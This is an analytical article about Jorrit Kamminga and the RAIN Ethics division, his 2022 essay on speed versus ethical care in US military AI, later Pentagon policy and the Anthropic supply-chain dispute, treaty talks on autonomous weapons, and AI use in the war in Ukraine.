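# Jorrit Kamminga and RAIN Ethics: research and commentary on AI in defence

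## RAIN Ethics and the company behind it, 2021 to 2026

RAIN Ethics, which the company also wrote as RAIN+ Ethics, was the ethics division of RAIN Research Group, a Virginia start-up that sold research on artificial intelligence (AI) and defence. Jorrit Kamminga, a Dutch political scientist, directed it in 2022. The division produced short introductions and one-minute videos on the arguments about military AI, and Kamminga set out his own views in signed articles. The company has since changed its name to RAINCLOUD and its business to running an online network for people in the defence industry. Its recent press releases do not mention an ethics division.

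Most public information about the company comes from its own publicity. Press releases are good evidence of what RAIN wanted to sell, to whom, and under which job titles, but weak evidence of how many people bought the reports or watched the videos.

The terms "autonomous weapon" and "meaningful human control" recur in the debate that the division covered. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Much military AI is less autonomous than that. The news site Worldcrunch mentions software that helps drones and tanks navigate and recognise targets, and systems that already stop some fighter jets from flying into the ground. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a use of force to be responsible for it. People disagree about how much is enough. *Meaningful human control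 in defence applications*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, starts from the problem that people have to find a way to stay in charge as computers take over more tasks and make more decisions independently.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A program that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs can count cars for a town planner or find trucks for an artillery unit. *Taming the Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, calls it virtually impossible to establish in advance which applications of AI can become weapons. This makes it hard to define "the defence AI industry", and defining it was a large part of RAIN's business.

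### Kamminga and MacDonald before RAIN

Kamminga, born in 1976, came to AI late. He took a doctorate in international relations at the University of Valencia in 2014 with a thesis on alternative development, the policy of giving farmers in drug-producing countries other ways to earn a living. He mainly researched security and development in Afghanistan and Colombia, and worked for the charity Oxfam and for Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations. His books include a history of the Netherlands' twenty years in Afghanistan and a portrait of an Afghan policewoman.

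He also worked at the International Council on Security and Development (ICOS), a think tank that Norine MacDonald, a Canadian lawyer, founded in 2002 as the Senlis Council. According to The Alphen Group's biographical page *Norine MacDonald*, ICOS had offices in London, Paris, Brussels, Rio de Janeiro and Kabul, and field offices in Kandahar and Lashkar Gah, in southern Afghanistan. MacDonald later founded RAIN, so Kamminga was working for her again when he joined the company.

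According to the same biography, MacDonald completed a course on AI and business strategy at the MIT Sloan School of Management in September 2020. That year she also wrote a paper on competition in AI and drones with George Howell, who became one of RAIN's directors. The biography lists mapping the organisations that develop AI for defence and intelligence among her research interests, and RAIN turned this interest into a product line.

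Kamminga reportedly joined in January 2021. The earliest dated document to give his title, a press release from June 2022, lists him as director of RAIN+ Ethics. MacDonald was the founding president of the firm as a whole, but no source located so far shows who set up the ethics division, or when. Kamminga may have started it himself or taken it over.

### The company in 2022

In a release issued from Alexandria, Virginia, on 30 June, RAIN Research Group (2022) announced its first set of reports and mentioned an advisory board that included retired senior military officers. In a second release on 25 July, RAIN Research Group (2022) spelled out its name as "Researching the AI Nexus" and listed its intended customers as start-ups, venture capital firms, analysts and national security executives. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies in exchange for a share of them, had by 2022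 become important to a defence sector long dominated by a few large contractors.

Alongside ethics, the company had an industry division under Howell and a data division under Peter Wilcox. Howell said his division's job was to help customers keep track of the innovators, companies and investors behind the sector's growth. Wilcox placed the data division "at the heart of our organisation", because the directories depended on the connections it traced between people, firms and institutions.

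The RAIN 500 was a who's who of AI and defence in the United States. It covered institutions and 500 individuals whom RAIN judged to be shaping the field through leadership, technical innovation, policy, ethics or regulation. Kamminga was its lead author and, in promoting it, called it the first comprehensive report to map the people, the institutions and the links between them. In July he said such a report was useful because, in this sector, the people who develop the technology and those who set the political terms for its use matter as much as the technology itself. RAIN released free extracts on media coverage and on ten influential women in the field.

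Howell's RAIN VC report covered investment in a similar way. It profiled the 40 venture capital firms that RAIN considered the most important in defence, and 150 venture-backed companies that held contracts with the Department of Defense, the armed services or the intelligence agencies. Investors could use it to see who was already in the market, and start-ups to find potential funders.

Two further series of reports covered high-altitude platform systems and high-altitude long-endurance aircraft. These include balloons, airships and solar-powered planes that can stay in the stratosphere, far above normal air traffic, for long periods to watch the ground or relay signals. The analysts Rutger Veltman and Larein Zhang presented the reports as guides to platforms, investments, policy and military requirements, with trends and forecasts. Veltman called the militarisation of the stratosphere "unstoppable".

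None of these was an ethics product, although Kamminga, the director of the ethics division, led the work on one of them. His title describes only part of his work in 2022, when he also compiled a business directory. He was also the contact person listed at the end of the July release.

### What the ethics division made

The division's own formats were primers (short introductions to a topic) and 60-second videos. In both releases, the company briefly described them as outlining "the key issues". A brief search found no copy of the primers, the videos or the full RAIN 500, so their content cannot be judged.

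The fullest surviving piece of Kamminga's signed commentary is *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, an essay on speed and ethics that the American online magazine War on the Rocks published on 27 September 2022. Its author line identifies him as director of RAIN Ethics. In 2023 he and Robin Fontes, a retired US Army general, wrote an article about AI in the war in Ukraine.

Kamminga gave two explanations of the division's purpose within a month. In the June release, he said the impact of AI in defence "mandates a re-examination of the ethics of war". In July, he said the division helped clients understand the political, legal and ethical arguments and "prepare for the impact of new regulation".

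Re-examining the ethics of war is open-ended work with no particular customer. It covers when and how a state may fight, and anyone who reopens these questions for AI has to allow for the answer that some weapons should not exist. Preparing a client for regulation is a consultancy service. The consultant estimates what rules written by other people will require, and succeeds if the client is ready when they take effect.

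A single primer could serve both purposes. A drone company that wants to know whether a treaty on autonomous weapons is coming has to understand why people want one, and a decent account of the arguments for meaningful human control would be as useful to its managers as to a student. The purposes differ when it comes to judgement, because clients who pay for an account of the arguments have not asked whether they should stop selling something. The difference between the June and July wording may mean very little, since the July release was more of a sales document throughout. Still, it shows the range of services the company thought it could sell as "ethics".

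### From research firm to RAINCLOUD

By the summer of 2023 the company called itself RAIN Defense + AI and had a different product. *RAINCLOUD, a Defense + AI Platform Launches in Stornoway, Scotland* (2023), a release dated 28 August, announced the Scottish hub of an invitation-only online business network. Stornoway is the main town of the Outer Hebrides, where MacDonald had renovated a historic building. HIE, the public development agency for the Highlands and Islands, gave a grant towards the office. The company also had offices in Abu Dhabi and Washington, and its chief executive, Emmanuel Reinert, worked from the United Arab Emirates.

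Members of RAINCLOUD could contact others in the industry, join specialised groups and attend events. Companies could set up an online product booth in a "Digital Defense Show", experts could post in a "thought leadership" section, and the platform supplied selected industry news. Three advisers visited Stornoway to support the launch: two retired generals, John Nicholson of the US Army and Giles Hill of the British Army, and R. Scott Spellmeyer of the investment firm Cerberus Capital. The company did not mention an ethics division or any research reports for sale.

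"Trade network with a news feed" describes RAIN more accurately than "news organisation". In 2022 it sold directories and market studies and published some commentary. The case for calling it a news organisation is a little better from 2023, when news became one of the network's functions. But the releases contain no sign of reporters or original reporting, and much of the material that members see seems to be about the members. In September 2025 the cybersecurity firm Red Sky Alliance (2025) advertised its own podcast on the platform, inviting listeners to discover what set the company apart. IDGA's *RAINCLOUD DEFENSE*, an undated page from an organiser of defence conferences, calls the network a "digital ecosystem and business hub" and does not mention news.

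The network has grown, by its own count. Nicholson MacDonald Group (2026), a consultancy that MacDonald and Nicholson founded, stated on 17 April 2026 that RAINCLOUD DEFENSE, as the original platform is now called, had more than 6,600 vetted members in over 100 countries. The IDGA page gives figures of over 7,000 members and 5,000 companies, and offers free membership on application. Neither membership figure shows how many members are active. If joining is free, the company must get its income another way, and it has not explained how.

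A second platform, RAINCLOUD UKRAINA, is meant to connect international companies with Ukrainian partners for the country's reconstruction. *Rebuilding Ukraine* (Miller, von Friedeburg and colleagues, 2026), published on 15 April 2026 by the Citi Institute, the research arm of the American bank Citi, describes the platform as having two layers. The first is an invitation-only due-diligence process for companies, and the second is detailed data on the economy and infrastructure, intended to replace a general sense that Ukraine is dangerous with a region-by-region picture. The paper repeats a company estimate that 60 to 70 per cent of Ukrainian territory is not high risk.

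This corroboration is weaker than it looks, because Miller and colleagues thank MacDonald, Reinert and Kamminga as contributors and their account of the platform closely follows the company's own. They also write as though firms had already been using the data during the war. Two days later, however, Nicholson MacDonald Group was still offering a tour of a prototype and hoping to launch at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Gdańsk on 25 and 26 June. It is unclear whether the launch took place. The consultancy's release also called the platform "a key case study" in the Citi report, although it is one example on a single page.

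Kamminga stayed through these changes, but his titles changed and no longer mentioned ethics. One biography lists him as senior consultant for policy at RAINCLOUD, with AI ethics still among his specialities. The Citi report, which is probably more recent, lists him as "VP-Global" of RAINCLOUD GROUP. He is the press contact on the April 2026 release, a role he had also filled in July 2022.

RAIN Ethics most likely lapsed some time after September 2022, as the company moved from selling analysis to running a network. Nobody seems to have announced its end, and the unit's absence from press releases in 2023 and 2026 does not prove that it closed.

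### An ethics division with customers

RAIN's intended customers included start-ups that build military AI and the investors who finance them. Anyone who takes the ethics of military AI seriously will sometimes have to advise these customers to slow down, spend more on testing or not build a product. This raises the question of how freely RAIN Ethics could write as a division of the company.

There is a good argument for having ethicists close to the industry. Much of the detail of military AI is secret or commercially confidential, which makes it hard to assess from outside, and general principles do little to help an engineer who has to decide what a system does when its camera fails. In War on the Rocks, a team from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, described bringing lawyers, philosophers and military specialists into a Pentagon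 research project from the start. The project was for an autonomous system that would move ahead of a patrol in a city and pick out possible threats to soldiers and civilians. The group went through the system's components one by one and asked what legal and ethical problems each raised, which critics who arrive after the design is finished cannot do.

RAIN Ethics does not appear to have had access to actual military AI systems. Its publicity mentions primers, videos and advice, but no system reviews. It did know who builds, buys and pays for military AI. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that arms control initiatives on military AI aim to involve industry but give little attention to who should represent it. Someone who had compiled a directory of 500 people in the field could have suggested representatives. A venture capitalist who would never read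 a philosophy journal might also watch a one-minute video from the company that sold him his market research.

The argument against starts with how companies write about their own ethics. In 2018 Google decided to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and published a set of principles. *Taming the Killer Robot* finds those principles ambiguous, because Google never committed to fixed requirements that would show when military work was acceptable, and finds a similar reluctance in the corporate frameworks that followed. A precise standard might one day lose a company a contract, a risk it can avoid by staying vague. RAIN built no weapons and had no such contract to lose, but it did have buyers to keep. In the July 2022 release the company also took a side, stating that the United States must adopt emerging technology "more quickly and effectively"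 to stay competitive in defence.

Two months later its ethics director, Kamminga, published an essay criticising that preoccupation with speed. He wrote that AI ethics had become little more than a by-product of the fear of military defeat. He suggested that the Pentagon's ethical principles might be "ethics-washing", a show of concern in place of real concern, though he thought the public commitment still had some force. He also saw no political will in Washington to turn those principles into law, so he was unlikely to have written the essay to sell a regulation-readiness service.

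Kamminga names four companies, CalypsoAI, Fiddler AI, Robust Intelligence and TruEra, as having an opportunity to sell the Pentagon tools that make AI decisions easier to explain. He then says that explainability is an unfinished concept and may never guarantee responsible AI, which would be a poor way to promote their products. Nothing in the essay or the two releases links any of the four to RAIN as a client, though they were start-ups of roughly the kind RAIN hoped to have as customers. He criticises no company by name, but the essay is mainly about government policy, so governments get most of the criticism.

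This essay gives no reason to think that RAIN's customers shaped what Kamminga wrote, but it is only one piece, and he wrote it for an outside magazine with its own editors. The primers and videos would be a better test, because RAIN published those itself and meant them for clients. It would also help to know who paid for the division and whether anyone on the commercial side read its work before publication.

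The arrangement may have affected the division's survival more than its opinions. Unlike a university ethics centre, whose budget does not depend on what start-ups want to buy that year, RAIN Ethics belonged to a company that could change its product. Within about a year of the essay, the company was promoting an online product booth.

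## Speed against ethical care: Kamminga's 2022 argument and what followed

*More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile* begins with how the American military buys technology. By 2022, Kamminga writes, defence institutions had spent about a decade adopting Silicon Valley practices such as quick prototyping, lean start-up methods and constant software updates. For this they needed start-ups and the venture capital behind them. The change sharpened the tension between speed and "ethical due care", his phrase for the checks on harm, bias and responsibility that should accompany military AI. He mostly leaves the reason unstated, but checks take time, and a system that changes every few weeks needs them again after each change.

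The Pentagon, as the customer, could still insist on ethical checks, but Kamminga thinks it does not because it fears losing to a rival of comparable military strength. His main example is the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned that China might gain a decisive lead. He points out that the report did not make getting US ethical checks in order before fielding more AI its core recommendation. He calls ethics a by-product because, under this approach, it matters only as far as it helps or hinders the race. He also calls AI-enabled warfare a self-fulfilling prophecy, since states that arm because they expect an AI arms race help to produce one.

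Governments had set principles to counter this pressure, but nobody had the authority to enforce them. Around 30 countries wanted a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons in advance, but Kamminga did not expect a credible text. The biggest military powers preferred guidelines, more research or no change.

The title adapts an image from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics in modern science to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. The brake may work, but it is made for a much slower and lighter vehicle. Kamminga replaces the aeroplane with a hypersonic missile. The "more than" in his title expresses a hope that ethics can do better, but he writes in his last sentence that it will remain a bicycle brake for as long as countries think only about competing militarily.

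### Five principles and what they could become

The Pentagon adopted its principles in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under these principles, people remain answerable for what a system does, its makers take steps against unintended bias, and staff can understand and audit how it works. The system has defined uses and passes tests for them, and operators can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. NATO adopted similar principles in October 2021 and the United Kingdom did so in June 2022. Kamminga says both acted under American influence.

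He sees four possible roles for the framework based on these lists. It might be a stopgap until legislators write the principles into law. It might also replace law, as self-regulation or even as a case for deregulation. He sees some merit in this role, because a department that breaks a public promise has to account for it. The Pentagon could also use the framework to demand trustworthy and explainable products from its suppliers. Finally, the framework might set an example for states outside NATO. Even those that care little for the principles may have to take them seriously if they depend on technology from states that do.

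The leverage over suppliers depends partly on explainable AI, a set of methods for showing how a system reached its result. Many AI systems are "black boxes", meaning that even their developers cannot fully trace why an input led to a particular output. Suppose a program marks a lorry as a missile launcher. An explanation might show that the program had relied on the snow around the lorry, and the operator could then reject the result. Kamminga sees great potential in such tools, especially if they became mandatory. But the concept was unfinished, which made it hard to turn into a legal requirement. An explanation also doesn't justify a result, since it might accurately show why a system picked a target that nobody should have attacked. *Controlling Command*, an essay from the US National Defense University, ties authorisation for combat to clear, explainable reasoning, and such a rule would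 face both problems.

### The plan Kamminga overlooked

Kamminga writes that the Pentagon announced its principles with fanfare but had made no public statements about implementing them. This was wrong when he published the essay on 27 September 2022. The Department of Defense had released its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) three months earlier, on 22 June. A working council prepared the document on May 2021 orders from Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, who signed it. The trade publication FCW covered it the week it was released, in *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022), which described a "long-awaited" document of 47 pages.

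He probably missed the department-wide plan, rather than leaving it out because it was a plan and not a report of results. His next sentence names as the "best effort so far" a set of guidelines that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, published in November 2021. If guidelines count as implementation, a department-wide plan does too.

The mistake weakens his survey of the evidence more than his thesis. The Pathway set goals and lines of work for governance, buying, testing requirements, training and the trust of the soldiers who would use the systems. But it was internal policy, which a later defence secretary could rewrite without asking Congress. The announcement from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), also presents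 responsible AI as something the department needs "to maintain its competitive advantage". This wording strongly supports Kamminga's view of ethics as a by-product of rivalry.

### Political will against rivalry

Kamminga proposes modest remedies, asking allies to spend more on responsible AI, share research and practice, agree on definitions and bring in like-minded states beyond NATO. He finds common ground even in the divided debate on autonomous weapons, especially on meaningful human control. He also wants governments to treat ethics as an expression of national values, which would give them soft power, the ability to win others over by attraction instead of force. Finally, he says people have to decide where AI should not be used in defence, because building principles into systems from the start "only gets us halfway".

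Kamminga acknowledges that neither international legislation nor ethical regulation will be enough. AI ethics usually tries to close information gaps, and defence has many of them, both between rivals and between governments and their own parliaments. Even a thorough ethics of military AI would not settle when a state may go to war.

The larger problem is that the argument is circular. Early on, Kamminga says political will can help restore the balance between speed and care. Near the end, he says conflicting geopolitical and military interests will continue to keep ethics from getting a proper hearing. If rivalry stops governments from wanting restraint, calling for political will does not help much. Soft power gives a competitive government a selfish reason to behave well, but it makes ethics a by-product of competition again, this time for influence. A government that decided the influence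 was not worth the delay would drop ethics. Kamminga's answer is that ethics has inherent value whatever China or Russia might do, which gives governments a reason to care but does not ensure that they will.

The remedy is more plausible on a smaller scale. A state can give up a particular use of AI if it loses little by doing so, whatever its rivals do. When it would lose more, its rivals need to accept the limit too, and each side needs a way to check that the other is complying. This is harder than counting missiles, because an inspector cannot easily see how much of an attack a drone's software decides. Kamminga does not propose a solution to this problem, so political will alone is enough only for limits that a state can accept on its own.

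### Does careful AI win anyway?

Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defense in 2022, rejected the idea that speed and care conflict. In remarks that the CDAO quoted in its announcement, he said of advanced technology and American values that "we don't believe that we need to choose between them". The case for this view is strong, because software that mistakes buses for missile launchers both kills civilians and wastes ammunition, and the same test would catch both failures. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, warns that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and that this endangers military effectiveness as well as compliance with the law of war. On this view, an army gains nothing by skipping tests to field a weapon sooner, because the weapon may not work.

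Kamminga concedes much of this. He says that tools for finding bias, mistakes and hostile interference matter operationally and could also help with ethical problems. But he asks for systems that are both efficient and responsible, and a system can be one without the other. A commander who expects an attack next month may value a program that errs one time in ten over a better one in two years, while the people it wrongly identifies suffer the consequences. A system can also work exactly as its makers intended and serve a wrong purpose, so more testing would make an unjust surveillance programme more accurate without making it just.

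So the objection shows that ethics does more than slow development, because a large part of it, the part about reliability, is ordinary good engineering. But the objection does not settle how long to test when a rival may be ahead, or which systems a state should refuse to build however well they perform.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. The memo sides with speed in the conflict Kamminga described between speed and ethical care. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race and that therefore "speed wins". He considers moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", probably in the technical sense of how well an AI system does what people intend. Kamminga worried in 2022 that talk of an AI arms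 race might sound alarmist, but Hegseth uses the phrase without that reservation.

Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must include a clause permitting "any lawful use".

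Defense One (2026) listed responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to eliminate. The memo's own list of blockers covers data sharing, security approvals, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", but not responsible AI. Hegseth addresses that in a separate section, where he dismisses "utopian idealism" in the heading and rejects models with ideological tuning or with usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. His decision to list testing as a blocker may matter more than that heading, because testing is where Austin's case for having both speed and care is strongest, and Hegseth treats it as a source of delay.

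The memo neither mentions nor withdraws the five principles of 2020, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with its directives. The principles were vulnerable to such an order because they were only internal policy. In 2022 Kamminga thought Congress was unlikely to write them into law. Had it done so, "any lawful use" would have had to comply with them, and the board could not have waived them. His idea that a public promise would force the department to explain itself has not held up well, since Hegseth could change the meaning of "responsible AI" in a paragraph.

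The memo counts against Kamminga's pessimism in one respect. Rivalry with China was constant from 2020 to 2026, yet over those years the Pentagon adopted principles, wrote a plan to carry them out and then changed course. Rivalry evidently leaves room for political choice, whether toward ethical principles or away from them. Others have described the change in terms close to Kamminga's. Months before the memo, Schwarz (2025) wrote in *On the new demise of ethics* that ethics had taken "a leave of absence" from a military world in which AI was becoming basic infrastructure.

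### A supplier with limits of its own

The contract clause soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions on use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause.

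Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two different laws, which let it exclude Anthropic's products. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a broader law from 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.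 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

Kamminga had imagined the Pentagon using its buying power to hold suppliers to ethical standards. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon instead used that power to remove limits the supplier had asked for. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinions at length.

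Both sides also claimed to be defending reliability. Amodei said the model was not dependable enough for autonomous killing, while the Washington majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. Austin's belief that ethics and effectiveness go together doesn't resolve this dispute, which is over who decides when a system is ready. Kamminga's remedy also leaves that question open. He says that "we" should decide as human beings where to draw the line, but not whether "we" means voters, ministers, officers or the firms that build the systems. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell even denied wanting the uses Anthropic refused to allow, which were mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. If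 so, the two sides were fighting more over authority than over any planned use.

Explainability also came up in court, though not in the way Kamminga had hoped. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a report on the hearing in Washington, quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box", which supports the government's distrust. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If opacity justifies excluding one supplier, the Pentagon ought to worry about all of them, yet Hegseth's strategy does not require AI systems to explain their decisions.

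### The treaty that did not start

Kamminga's scepticism about treaties has held up. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. The main forum for discussing one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 member states could not agree even on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Formal negotiations have not begun, and only weeks of 2026 remain.

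Other parts of his account are out of date. He saw no prospect of a credible text soon, but Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, wrote that the delegates were going to Geneva to discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument. Support also looks broader. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, issued midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots gave its own count of governments in favour. That figure is not directly comparable with Kamminga's 30, who wanted a pre-emptive ban, because a binding instrument could regulate some weapons and prohibit others. Meaningful human control, which he had identified as common ground, was also the theme of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made to the delegates on 18 November.

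The convention works by consensus, so 98 governments cannot outvote a few objectors. They could write a treaty among themselves outside it, as states did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China, whose rivalry Kamminga thought would keep ethics out of military AI, never joined the landmine treaty.

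## Ukraine as a testing ground: the 2023 article and what followed

About six months after his essay on speed and ethics, Kamminga wrote *Ukraine: A Living Lab for AI Warfare* with Robin Fontes, whose last army post was deputy commanding general for operations at Army Cyber Command. The article, about a war in which both sides were using military AI, appeared in National Defense, the magazine of an American defence trade association.

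One biography of Kamminga dates the article to March 2024, almost certainly a year too late. Daniel Pereira reproduced most of the article in OODA Loop's *Ukraine is a Master Class in Cyber Defense*, which he wrote "a year and change" into the war, when a Russian spring offensive was still expected. That points to spring 2023. GZERO Media's *Ukraine's AI battlefield* also quoted the article's phrase "living lab for AI warfare" in February 2024, before the biography's date.

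### A drone war and an AI war

Commentators had called the Russian invasion the first TikTok war, a technology war and the first full-scale drone war. Fontes and Kamminga replied that a drone war "is not immediately an AI war". A soldier can steer a cheap drone into a trench without AI by watching its camera feed. With machine vision, the soldier picks out a vehicle on the screen and the drone follows it by itself for the last stretch. A fully autonomous drone flies to an area and its software chooses the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reported that as late as August 2026 the two armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets that an operator had already chosen.

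The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called AI weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Fontes and Kamminga asked whether that revolution was under way in Ukraine and answered "not yet". But they also called the country a laboratory for the next form of war, where companies and armies were adapting AI systems for immediate use. Later studies of the fighting can test their view of the present, but testing their view of the future will partly require evidence from wars that have not happened.

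They measured Ukraine against four forecasts:

- **Hyperwar** is the term of John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who founded an AI company. It means warfare that AI controls, with little or no human decision-making.
- **Algorithmic warfare**, as former Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work and others use the term, has autonomous systems and weapons choosing their own course of action according to the situation.
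- **Mosaic warfare** comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It is a more tactical idea, in which a force combines conventional platforms with uncrewed ones to gain an advantage in battle.
- **Software-defined warfare** is a vision from Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, and the retired general Jack Shanahan. It makes software the crucial part of how a military builds its fighting systems.

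Fontes and Kamminga write that all four concepts envisage a battlefield where a network links every sensor to the weapons and forces that can act on its data. They judged that Ukraine fell short of this. But hyperwar and algorithmic warfare concern how much people still decide, while the other two mainly concern how an army equips and organises itself. An army could adopt much of mosaic warfare and still have a person approve every strike. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* argues that Ukraine has already adopted much of it, with cheap uncrewed systems, decentralised decisions and short delays between spotting a target and firing at it. In a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, Kasapoglu even applies the word "hyperwar" to Ukraine, although the battle networks he describes still include human command.

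### What AI did in the first year

According to Fontes and Kamminga, AI was used most widely in the war for geospatial intelligence, which means working out what is where from images and location data. Neural networks combined satellite pictures with drone video and ground-level photographs, some of them from social media. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplied software for following troop movements and assessing damage. Planet Labs, BlackSky and Maxar produced satellite images, some of which reached the Ukrainian government almost instantly.

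In March 2022 Ukraine's defence ministry began to use face recognition from the American company Clearview AI. The software helped identify dead soldiers, find Russian attackers and counter false information. Another American company, Primer, applied its AI tools to Russian troops' unencrypted radio messages. Soldiers have their own slang for weapons, so developers had to keep retraining such tools to recognise it.

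For cyber defence, the article relies on a June 2022 report in which Microsoft credited Ukraine's relative success partly to AI that helps detect threats. Microsoft had an interest in that finding because it was also supplying Ukraine with cloud services. Fontes and Kamminga also write that propagandists had used AI to generate faces for fake social media accounts. They expected disinformation to get worse as software became able to write messages and recommendation algorithms directed them to the right readers.

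The article is a commentary, and the vLex database labels it as one. Fontes and Kamminga gathered public reports and interpreted them. Their examples are good evidence that people were using AI for these tasks, but poor evidence of how much it affected the fighting. Measuring that would take a comparison, say between units that had the software and similar units that did not. The article is vaguer still about drones. It mentions autonomous "capabilities in flight, targeting, and firing", which leaves open how often anyone switched them on.

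Ordinary software makes the effect of AI even harder to isolate. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes Kropyva, a program that volunteers developed in 2014. A soldier enters enemy coordinates on a tablet, and the program sends them to the nearest available artillery battery with the aim already calculated. It can cut the time between an order and a strike to a tenth of what it was, and at least 90 per cent of Ukrainian artillery units have adopted it. The volunteers built such systems without machine learning, but an outside observer who saw how fast the guns responded could easily have credited AI.

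### Learning from a long war

The article's best argument for the word "laboratory" is that an AI system, unlike a shell, can improve with data from its use in war. Drones film vehicles in snow, under trees and beneath camouflage nets. People label the vehicles in the images, developers train a model on them, and soldiers use the new version at the front. Developers then use its failures to train the next version, and a war that lasts for years lets them repeat the process many times.

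Fontes and Kamminga end the article with what they call a "tragic paradox": each day of killing also produces real battlefield data, which is used to train AI systems "not to stop the suffering and end the war" but to fight the next war better.

The amount of data has grown greatly since then. Oleksandr Dmitriev founded OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. He told Reuters that, by his own count, the system had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022 (Hunder, 2024, *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*). "This is food for the AI," he said in the version published by the Shepparton News. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, repeated the figure in October 2025.

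In *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, Ritters (2026) later reported that a government portal held "more than two million hours", with the same conversion into 228 years. Ritters may have borrowed OCHI's figure, or the two archives may overlap. An archive that grows by five terabytes a day, as Ritters also reports, should be much larger than it was 18 months earlier.

The defence ministry opened its data to allies and companies in March 2026. The access seems to be much narrower than the "direct access" Ritters describes. CEPA, a think tank on European security, reports that companies get data selected for their needs while the government keeps control of the full database. A ministry official says in UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, that developers submit their code to a secure platform, which trains the model without giving them the footage.

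The ministry's collection includes millions of annotated images, which probably matter more than the hours of video, because a model needs examples with the targets marked to learn to recognise them. Footage also goes out of date, so a model can learn to recognise something Russian forces have stopped doing. Ukrainian executives told CSIS that Russian forces used to take a month or more to adapt to a new Ukrainian technology and now sometimes need two or three days.

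### How far AI has changed the fighting

The "not yet" of 2023 remained fair for at least another year and a half. CNAS's *Roles and Implications of AI in the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict* (July 2023) described AI chiefly as a tool for making sense of data. A CSIS study with information up to October 2024 still found AI in experimental use and mostly in supporting roles. Besides autonomy, the study lists open-source intelligence, command and control, mine clearance, training and damage assessment. A second CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), found significant progress in partial autonomy, but also that people still played a critical part in decisions to attack.

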